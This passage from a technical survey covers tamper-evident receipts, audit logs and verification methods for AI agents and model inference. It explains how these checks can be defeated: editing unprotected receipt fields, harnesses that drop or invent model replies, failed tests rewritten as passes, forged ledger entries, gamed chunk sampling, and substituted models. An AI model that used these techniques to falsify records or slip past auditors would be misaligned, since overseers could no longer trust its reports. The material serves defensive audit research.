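| Count from 3 to 5 | Yes | "Alice sent you 5 emails" passes |
| Sender from Alice to Bob | Yes | The program accepts Bob as the sender |
| Duration from 150 ms to 15 ms | Yes | A slow call looks fast |
| Tool name or output hash | No | The program rejects the receipt |
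| Whole receipt deleted | No tag left to check | A true report looks like a fabricated call |

The program compares the count and the facts with the model's claims, so these fields most need protection. The gap doesn't affect the benchmark, where nobody altered the storage, but it matters for later audits, which Basu also lists as a use of the receipts.

The simplest remedy is to compute the tag over every field except the tag itself. Alternatively, an auditor who has the raw output can check it against the output hash, which the tag does cover, and extract the count and facts again. The paper's verification steps don't include this check. The paper also withholds the link to its source code for anonymous review, so readers can't tell whether the software follows the printed formula.

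The formula also omits the receipt's position and the previous receipt's tag. The verification program relies on a complete list of the session's receipts, but it couldn't tell from the tags if someone had removed receipts from the list.

### ZeroClaw's version

The agent software ZeroClaw bases its receipts on Basu's paper, but its tag covers the result itself, so changing "3 emails" to "5 emails" invalidates the tag. ZeroClaw therefore doesn't have the gap in the NABAOS formula.

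The formula that ZeroClaw Labs publishes joins the tagged fields without specifying separators or lengths. If the program does the same, an adversary might be able to move text from the inputs to the result without changing the tag, as in the Amazon flaw. Inputs in a format that marks its own end, such as JSON, would prevent this if the verifier enforced the format.

ZeroClaw also has no documented step that compares the model's statements with the tool results. In one example from ZeroClaw Labs, a reply gives the temperature in Istanbul as 16°C and ends with a receipt made up of a time and a tag. The user has no key to check the receipt with, and the receipt would look just as convincing below a wrong temperature. ZeroClaw writes receipts even for calls it blocked, so a receipt alone doesn't show that the tool ran.

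ZeroClaw Labs' *Module tool_receipts* describes the key as belonging to a session, which here lasts from the process's startup to its shutdown. All conversations and any helper agents in the process share this key, which the program keeps only in memory.

This arrangement protects the key from anyone who copies the disk. But once the process stops, nobody can check its receipts, not even the operator. A crash would make the receipts useless just when an investigator might want them. ZeroClaw Labs has no plans for verification across restarts. Its receipts are meant to catch a model's false reports while the program is running, and they are unsuitable for an audit months later.

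### Signed formats in Internet-Drafts

Several developers have proposed signed receipts that outsiders can check, and have published their proposals as Internet-Drafts. These are working documents that anyone can submit to the IETF. They aren't standards, and they lapse after six months at most unless renewed. The two drafts compared here date from August 2026 and lapse in early 2027.

*Signed Decision Receipts for Machine-to-Machine Access Control* (Farley, 2026) describes receipts that record whether a policy allowed an agent to use a tool. For example, a receipt may show that the policy denied a request to delete a database because the agent's trust level was too low. *Signed, Hash-Chained Action Receipts for AI Agents* (Sahu, 2026) describes receipts that record an attempted action and whether it succeeded.

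| | Decision receipts (August 2026) | Action receipts (August 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Main content | Whether the policy allowed the call | What the agent attempted and whether it succeeded |
| Signature | Ed25519 by default, with others allowed | Ed25519 |
| Link to the previous receipt | Optional | Required after the first receipt |
| What the link covers | The whole previous receipt in canonical JSON | The exact bytes of the previous receipt |
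| Position number | None | None |
| Missing receipts at the end | Not detected without outside information | Not detected without outside information |

A decision receipt records whether a tool call was permitted. Farley warns that "allow" doesn't mean the tool ran, and that showing it ran requires a second receipt, written after the call. To protect privacy, Farley also forbids raw tool inputs in receipts. A program like the one in NABAOS therefore couldn't use a decision receipt alone to check how many emails Alice sent.

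The two drafts also differ in how they compute the link. Sahu hashes the exact bytes, so the verifier and the signer don't have to agree on a canonical form to check the chain. But a database that reorders the fields or adds spaces will break the chain. In Sahu's test example, changing the user's name from "alice" to "mallory" in the first receipt invalidates that receipt's signature and breaks the link in the second.

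Sahu's format has a smaller version of the gap in NABAOS. Developers may add their own fields, but the signature doesn't cover them. The link in the next receipt does cover them, so an added field in the latest receipt is unprotected until another receipt follows. Until then, an adversary could change an added result count, for example, without detection. Sahu says the signed set must be extended to include any field that needs protection.

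Both drafts also address an adversary who signs a false log with their own key. Sahu includes the public key in each receipt but requires the verifier to compare it with one obtained elsewhere. Farley forbids verifiers from trusting a key just because it came with the receipt.

A third draft, *Signed Execution Receipts for AI Agent Tool Calls (XAIP Receipts)* (xkumakichi, 2026), takes a different approach by letting the caller add a second signature, so a receipt need not depend on one party's claim alone.

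### Legal requirements and standards

Under Article 12 of the EU AI Act, a high-risk AI system must be able to log events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use. For remote biometric identification, the logs must record at least the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input data that led to a match, and the people who verified the results. The article doesn't require tags, signatures or any other form of tamper evidence.

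It also doesn't apply yet. Under an amendment the European Union adopted in 2026, the rules take effect on December 2, 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as remote biometric identification, and on August 2, 2028 for AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030. An ordinary email assistant would usually not count as high-risk.

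Two technical standards are meant to fill in the details. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported in June 2026 that the international standard ISO/IEC 24970 had reached its final draft and that the European standard EN 18229-1 was out for consultation. At about the same time, ISO's *Artificial intelligence* listed ISO/IEC 24970 as under publication. The European standard matters more for compliance, because companies that follow a harmonized standard are presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements.

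*EU AI Act* (2025), by the German engineering association VDE, summarizes an earlier draft of the ISO standard. That draft called for secure storage, backups and rules on who may read, write or delete logs, but it left the record format open. The summary mentions no requirement for tamper evidence. Sahu likewise writes that neither the Act nor the ISO standard prescribes a common record format with integrity protection. Access rules can keep outsiders from changing a log, but they don't help an auditor detect a change by an insider with write permission.

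The IETF draft AIMS, on authentication and authorization for AI agents, goes further by requiring that audit records "MUST be tamper-evident" (quoted in Zhao, 2026, *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*). Unlike the individual proposals above, the draft has been adopted by an IETF working group, but it is still unfinished and creates no legal duty. Zhao notes that the draft's minimum fields include the requested action but not details such as an email's recipient. A tamper-evident log could therefore meet the minimum without showing whom the agent had emailed.

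## Guarding against a recorder that omits or falsifies

A valid tag shows that someone with the key wrote the record, but not that the record is true or that the recorder wrote down everything that happened.

A record can be wrong from the start for three reasons:

- The recorder observes the wrong point, as in the earlier example where it writes z₂ = 4 although the next part of Belay's model reads 12. Nobody has to be dishonest for this to happen.
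- Someone controls the recorder. An intruder may have replaced its software, or the company that owns it may want a clean audit. Neither needs to steal the key, since the recorder tags whatever it receives.
- Some of the computation bypasses the recorder. If an agent can start a program directly as well as through its runtime, the runtime writes no receipt for the direct call and leaves no gap in the positions.

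A designer can test for a wrong observation point or a bypass by deliberately changing a state or an action and checking that the receipts change too. These tests can't rule out that someone will take over the recorder later.

### False records with a valid hash chain

Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, tested dishonest recording on coding agents. A coding agent consists of a language model and a harness, the software that passes messages to and from the model, calls tools for it and usually writes the only record of the run. They added a hash chain to the record of a harness called aider, then made the harness record runs dishonestly as they happened. The harness left the model's reply out of the record in 14 runs and added a sentence the model never produced in another 14. The hash chain verified in all 28 runs. A keyed chain would have verified too, because the harness would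 have held the key.

Dai and colleagues also audited sixteen agent frameworks and found none that keeps a record an outsider can check without trusting the software that wrote it. Three keep a log that the software can only add to, and one of these has a checksum, but the same software computes it. The other thirteen keep no such log. A language model classified the frameworks from their source code and was required to cite the lines it relied on. A model from another company gave the same result for fifteen of the sixteen and partial credit for the other.

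Records can also lose content unintentionally. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, accepts one tool call per turn. When the model requests several at once, SWE-agent rejects the whole message and tells the model to request just one. The record looks complete but includes neither the message nor the rejection. SWE-agent rejected replies for this or a similar reason in 19 of 28 runs with one model. Among 365 unaltered records from five harnesses, Dai and colleagues found 33 that would mislead a reader, nearly all from SWE-agent.

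A careful reader can't be relied on to notice that a record has been altered. Dai and colleagues made one change to each of 115 records and refined the changes until a strong model, shown both versions side by side, couldn't pick the altered one more often than chance. They then showed readers one version at a time.

| Reader | Altered records called altered | Unaltered records called altered |
|---|---|---|
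| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| Majority of three people | 37% | 10% |

Omitted replies were even harder to detect. Claude Sonnet 5 flagged 7 of the 14 records with an omitted reply as unfaithful, but it also flagged 5 of the 13 honest records. A more capable model might detect more of the clumsy alterations, but some omissions leave no evidence in the record.

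### Identical records, identical verdicts

Zhao proves that no method of reading a record can overcome this. The proof concerns a claim that every action of a certain kind met a stated policy, and it makes these assumptions:

- The audited party writes its own records and may sign them. It can leave out actions, but it never records an action it didn't take.
- An independent writer accurately records everything that passes through it, and the audited party can't alter or forge those records.
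- The auditor's rule is sound, meaning that it returns "supported" only if the claim is true and "contradicted" only if the claim is false. It can also return "undecidable".

The argument has three steps:

1. Take two possible histories that leave the same records, with the claim true in one and false in the other.
2. The rule sees only the records, so it returns the same verdict for both.
3. "Supported" would be wrong in one history and "contradicted" in the other, so a sound rule must return "undecidable".

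Suppose a company claims that a person approved every email its agent sent. The agent sends emails A and B with approval and C without, and leaves C out of its log. The log is the same as if the agent had sent only A and B, so its signatures and hash chains still verify. A checkpoint held by an outsider doesn't help either, because C never entered the log that the checkpoint covers.

A mail gateway run by a different team would record email C and so distinguish the two histories. That record shows only that the agent sent C, so to refute the claim the auditor also needs a complete log of approvals with none for C. One unapproved email is enough to refute the claim, but supporting it requires independent records that would reveal any such email.

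The same reasoning applies to an internal state. In one history, Belay's model uses z₂ = 4 and z₃ = 5. In another, it uses z₂ = 12 and z₃ = 13, but a faulty recorder writes 4 and 5. The packages are identical, and the answer is 5 both times. A verifier with no other evidence can accept "z₂ = 4" only by assuming that the recorder is honest.

Zhao's first assumption rules out invented entries like those in the aider experiment. Dropping it wouldn't make a self-written log more convincing, because even more histories could then have produced the same records. The assumption about the independent writer matters more, because a real gateway can fail, miss some traffic or cooperate with the company. Zhao constructed the email example and did not test the method on a running agent.

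### A second writer

A second writer gives the auditor another account to compare with the recorder's. Dai and colleagues built one around two things that a harness has to do, which are calling the model and acting on the computer:

1. The harness can reach the model only through a proxy, which logs every request and reply.
2. A separate process logs every program the agent starts, including whether it reported success or failure, and every file that changes.
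3. Both logs go into a ledger that the harness can't write to. Each entry contains a hash of the one before, and a public service timestamps the latest.
4. After the run, a program splits the harness's record into units, such as one message or one tool result.
5. It reports anything in the ledger that the record lacks as an omission, and anything in the record that the ledger lacks as an invention or a rewrite.

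This comparison exposed all 28 falsified aider records. Dai and colleagues then tried it on altered records, reading each one without access to the original, as an auditor would have to.

| | Records in five formats | Runs with a third company's model |
|---|---|---|
| Omissions reported | 43 of 44 | 29 of 30 |
| Inventions reported | 38 of 43 | 19 of 19 |
| Rewrites reported | 28 of 28 | 16 of 17 |
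| All alterations reported | 109 of 115 | 64 of 66 |
| Clean records wrongly flagged | 1 of 115 | 0 of 84 |

The second column, which covers the runs with the third company's model, is the better evidence because Dai and colleagues fixed every rule before the first run. The comparison needs a list of exemptions, since a harness legitimately writes some text of its own. For the five-format test, they completed that list after reading the records. With only the exemptions they had named beforehand, the program would have flagged 37 clean records instead of one. In the runs with the third company's model, the program reported omissions in 15 of the 84 clean records, but those reports were correct because SWE-agent had dropped tool calls.

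An adversary who knows the rules is better able to evade them. Dai and colleagues gave a model the rules and the ledger and asked it to invent entries that would pass. All 65 attempts with new text failed, but all 35 that reused a genuine sentence from the same record succeeded, since the ledger did contain that sentence. After a one-line change that let each ledger entry match only one unit, all 50 further attempts failed. The stricter rule also flagged 2 of 21 clean records from one harness.

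The main objection is that a second writer can confirm only what it sees, and only if it's honest. Dai and colleagues set up a harness to change failed test results to passes before the model saw them, so the false results also entered the ledger's log of model traffic. The other log still showed that the test program had reported failure, which exposed all 11 cases. But the last tool result of a run never goes back to the model, so a harness can rewrite that result's text without contradicting the ledger.

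The operator of the ledger could also falsify it. The company that provides the model may have its own copy of every call, and in Dai and colleagues' test all 708 of its copies matched the ledger exactly. If nobody else has a copy, the auditor must trust the operator. The ledger needed 1.08 times as much storage as the records it was used to check, but took up 2.78 times as much in the form they stored it.

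### Receipts signed by the receiving service

The service that an agent calls can also act as the second writer. The tool receipts described earlier come from the agent's own runtime, so they don't protect against a dishonest operator. Figuera (2026), in *Notarized Agents*, proposes a protocol called Sello in which the receiving service signs instead:

1. The agent presents an authorization token signed by its issuer. The token contains the public encryption key of the agent's owner.
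2. The service checks the token and performs or refuses the request.
3. The service writes a receipt with hashes of the input and output, encrypts it for the owner and signs it with its own private key.
4. It submits the receipt to a public log that nobody can edit without detection.
5. The owner later searches the log for the token's hash, checks each receipt's signature and its proof of inclusion in the log, then decrypts it.

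Neither the agent nor its operator has the service's key, so neither can forge a receipt. On a laptop, creating a receipt took about 0.45 milliseconds and checking one took 0.28, not counting the time to send it to a public log. Each receipt is 467 bytes.

A service that colludes with the operator can sign a false receipt. If the agent acts without calling a participating service, no receipt exists. The log's operator can also return ten receipts when there are twenty, and all ten will verify. Figuera suggests using several independent logs, or downloading a whole log and searching it locally. Services' lack of incentive to take part is the larger obstacle for now, and Figuera put adoption at zero in May 2026.

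### Hardware that attests the recorder's code

Instead of adding another observer, a designer can let the verifier check which program the recorder is running. A trusted execution environment can produce an attestation, a signed statement that identifies the program loaded into it. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, use this to show that an agent's response passed through a guardrail, a program that checks responses for problems such as unsafe content. A recorder could take the guardrail's place:

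1. The developer publishes the program's source code and loads the program into the protected environment. The platform computes a hash of it, called a measurement.
2. The program loads the developer's private agent, which the measurement doesn't cover.
3. When a user sends a prompt, the program passes it to the agent, checks the response and hashes the prompt and response together.
4. The platform signs the measurement and this hash with a key that the developer can't access.
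5. The user computes the expected measurement from the published code, recomputes the hash of the prompt and response, and checks the signature.

In tests, the user's check detected all 10 changes to the guardrail's code, all 100 changes to an attestation and all 100 changes to a response. Generating responses and running the guardrail took 25% to 38% longer than on an ordinary server. Each attestation added about 0.1 seconds, and checking one took 5 milliseconds. The server cost $0.192 an hour, 18.5 times the $0.0104 for an ordinary server, mainly because the protected environment has to hold the whole program in memory.

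The attestation identifies the program but doesn't show that the program is correct. A recorder that reads z₂ at the wrong point would still receive a valid attestation. Jin and colleagues also warn that a bug might let the unmeasured agent run commands inside the protected environment and bypass the guardrail. Restricting the agent to text instructions, with no code of its own, reduces that risk.

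Duddu, Caulfield and He (2026), in *KNOX*, apply attestation to a complete execution trace. Their system is meant for regulators who want to test an agent without seeing the model's parameters. A monitor inside the protected environment compares each proposed tool call with a plan and blocks any call that differs. It then adds the call and its verdict to a hash chain:

cᵢ = H( cᵢ₋₁ ‖ i ‖ mᵢ )

Here i is the event's position and mᵢ is the hash of its record. Anyone could compute a consistent chain of plain hashes for a run that never happened, so the hardware signs the last value, together with a hash that covers how the events branch among several agents. One signature protects the whole trace, and attestation adds less than 1% to the running time.

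Running the model itself in protected hardware adds more overhead. *IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of about 20% on an NVIDIA H100 and notes that only certain GPUs support running models this way.

An auditor who relies on attestation doesn't have to take the operator's word about the software, but does have to trust the hardware maker. In Proof-of-Guardrail, the auditor also has to trust Amazon, whose cloud system measures the program. An attacker who extracts a signing key or breaks the isolation may be able to obtain valid attestations for false records. Duddu and colleagues exclude attacks by someone with physical access to the machine, which is a serious gap if the audited company owns it.

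KNOX also has a possible bypass. Its monitor can't observe what a tool does internally, so separate filters limit which operating-system functions the tool may use, but the attestation doesn't directly show that those filters were installed. Duddu and colleagues propose measuring the filters too.

### Recomputing and sampling

An auditor who has the model can rerun it and compare the internal states with the recorded ones. Exact digests rarely match because of rounding, so TOPLOC compares the numbers approximately:

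1. As the provider generates text, it takes the last layer's activations every 32 tokens and selects the 128 largest values, which rounding affects least.
2. It computes a polynomial that passes through all 128 pairs of position and value, and stores the polynomial's coefficients. This takes 258 bytes instead of 262 KB for all the activations of 32 tokens in Llama 3.1 8B.
3. The verifier feeds the finished text through the same model in one pass, which is much faster than generating it token by token, and selects its own 128 largest values.
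4. At each of those positions, it uses the polynomial to recover the provider's value. It counts how many values differ in their exponent and measures the remaining differences in the others.
5. It rejects the text if more than 38 exponents differ, or if the average or median of the remaining differences is too large.

Ong and colleagues found at most 28 differing exponents when honest runs used different GPUs or software, and at least 67 when someone had secretly added instructions to the prompt. The check also detected every substituted model they tried. Small prompt edits are harder to detect, and the margin is narrow when a provider uses 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones.

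TOPLOC also fails to detect a provider who generates the text with a cheaper model and then runs it through the advertised one. The provider can then submit the advertised model's real activations for that text, even though that model didn't generate it.

TOPLOC examines only the last layer, so it can also miss changes in earlier ones. *TensorCommitments* (Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026) tested TOPLOC against attacks that included noise in early layers and subtle prompt changes, and TOPLOC detected 82.6% of them. In the paper's own system, the provider commits to the internal state after every block of layers before learning which blocks the verifier will examine. The verifier then recomputes selected numbers from the committed inputs and the model's parameters. This system detected 96% of the attacks. It added 0.97% to the provider's time for Llama 2 13B, and the verifier needed 12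 milliseconds and no GPU. Baser and colleagues tested their own system, partly on attacks taken from the TOPLOC paper, so other attackers may find more gaps.

An adversary can exploit a verifier's tolerance for small differences. *Seal, Then Sample* (Lim and Yong, 2026) cites a construction by Zamir in which deviations small enough to pass at every layer together steer the final result.

IMMACULATE is designed for companies that keep their models private. For every request, the provider commits to the scores from which the model chose its tokens. The auditor sends requests that look like any other user's and reveals its identity only after receiving the replies. The provider must then recompute those runs at higher precision, following the same choices, and prove how far the new scores are from the committed ones. The difference is rarely large if the provider ran the model honestly.

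Committing to the scores reduced throughput by at most 1%. Each proof took 400 to 900 times as long as the original run, but the provider has to make very few. If the provider cheats on 10% of requests and an audit detects only 1% of the dishonest replies, about 3,000 audits give a 95% chance of detecting the fraud. Guo and colleagues measured detection rates of at least 1.3% for reduced precision and over 40% for a substituted model. Their prototype computes the proofs in protected hardware, so it still requires trust in the hardware's manufacturer.

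Random audits work against a provider that cheats often to save money. They're a poor defense against a provider that falsifies the record of one customer's disputed run, because the auditor tests only its own requests. The customer would have to ask for a proof before the provider deleted the stored scores.

### Cryptographic proofs of inference

A cryptographic proof can show that a computation followed the stated rules without requiring the verifier to repeat it or trust special hardware. Proving every step is slow. According to Baser and colleagues, a system called zkLLM takes 803 seconds to prove one run of Llama 2 13B. Lim and Yong reduce the cost by proving only part of each run:

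1. The provider registers the model by publishing commitments to its parameters.
2. It runs the model and divides the computation into chunks, roughly two per layer. It commits to the activations at every boundary between chunks.
3. Only then does the verifier choose some chunks at random. The chunks that touch the prompt or the answer are always included.
4. For each chosen chunk, the provider proves that the output activations follow from the input activations and the registered parameters.
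5. The verifier checks the proofs and confirms that neighboring chunks share the same committed boundary.

| Model | Chunks proved | Time to commit and prove | Time to check | Chance of covering one false chunk away from the ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama 1.1B | 7 of 47 | 277 s | 1.7 s | 11.1% |
| TinyLlama 1.1B | 47 of 47 | 1,256 s | 17.7 s | 100% |
| Llama 2 70B | 5 of 163 | 1,259 s | 46.3 s | 1.9% |

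These runs allowed at most eight tokens. Lim and Yong also needed 13.5 hours to run the 70B model in the whole-number form that the proof requires. They used test parameters for the proof system, and whoever generated those parameters could exploit them to forge proofs. A real service would need a secure setup.

If M chunks are open to random selection, b of them are false and the verifier picks s, the chance of picking at least one false chunk is:

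p = 1 − C(M − b, s) / C(M, s)

C(n, s) is the number of ways to choose s items from n. For the 70B model, M = 161, b = 1 and s = 3, so p = 3/161. Raising this to 95% would take 160 independent audits of the same fault. In a dispute over a single run, the auditor can instead ask for proofs of the remaining chunks, provided the company has kept the trace and has enough computing power to produce them.

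The random choice of chunks to check has to come from outside, after the provider has committed to a single version. If the choice depends only on the commitments, the provider can invent a boundary, see which chunks are selected, and try another boundary until the selection misses the false chunks. On GPT-2, a small older model, each try took 12.5 milliseconds, and with three random chunks the attack needed 1.35 tries on average.

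A proof also covers only the whole-number version of the model. For TinyLlama, this version and the original had the same most likely next token at about 85% of 334,705 positions. Lim and Yong caution that a proof made by replaying a run on this version isn't evidence that the original model ran earlier.

### Confirming an internal state

| Remedy | What it proves | Whom the verifier still trusts | Typical cost | Can it confirm an internal state? |
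|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second writer | The record agrees with what another party saw | The second writer | Storage for another log, or under 1 ms per signed receipt | No, only inputs, outputs and outside actions |
| Attested hardware | A known program wrote the record | The hardware maker and the program's authors | 25% to 38% more time in one system | Yes, if the model runs inside and the program reads the state where the model uses it |
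| Recomputation or sampled audit | The checked values fit the stated model | Whoever recomputes them, or their hardware | One more pass through the model, or slow proofs for a few requests | Approximately, for the states compared |
| Cryptographic proof | The checked steps follow from committed states and parameters | The proof system's software and setup | Minutes to hours per run | Yes, for the steps proved |

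Proof-of-Guardrail doesn't have access to the language models' internal states, because its tests used models on outside servers. KNOX runs the model in protected hardware, where a recorder could read those states, but it records tool calls instead.

Suppose a dishonest recorder reports z₂ = 12 and z₃ = 13 for the natural run of Belay's model. A second writer that sees only the prompt and the answer, 5, finds nothing wrong. Recomputing the run gives z₂ = 4, which shows that the report is false. With cryptographic proofs, the company could prove the steps from 12 to 13 and from 13 to 5, but not the step from the prompt to 12. Lim and Yong's method would always check that first step because it involves the prompt. In a deep network, the one false step could be in the middle, where a small sample would probably miss it.

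The altered run is harder to audit because recomputing from its prompt gives 4, but its genuine receipt contains 12. Recomputation and proofs of inference show what the model should have computed, whereas a receipt written at the point of use records what the system used, even if someone changed the state during the run. When the two disagree, either the recorder wrote a false value or something interfered with the model. Attesting the recorder's code can help the auditor tell which, as long as the hardware is sound and the recorder reads z₂ where the next step does.
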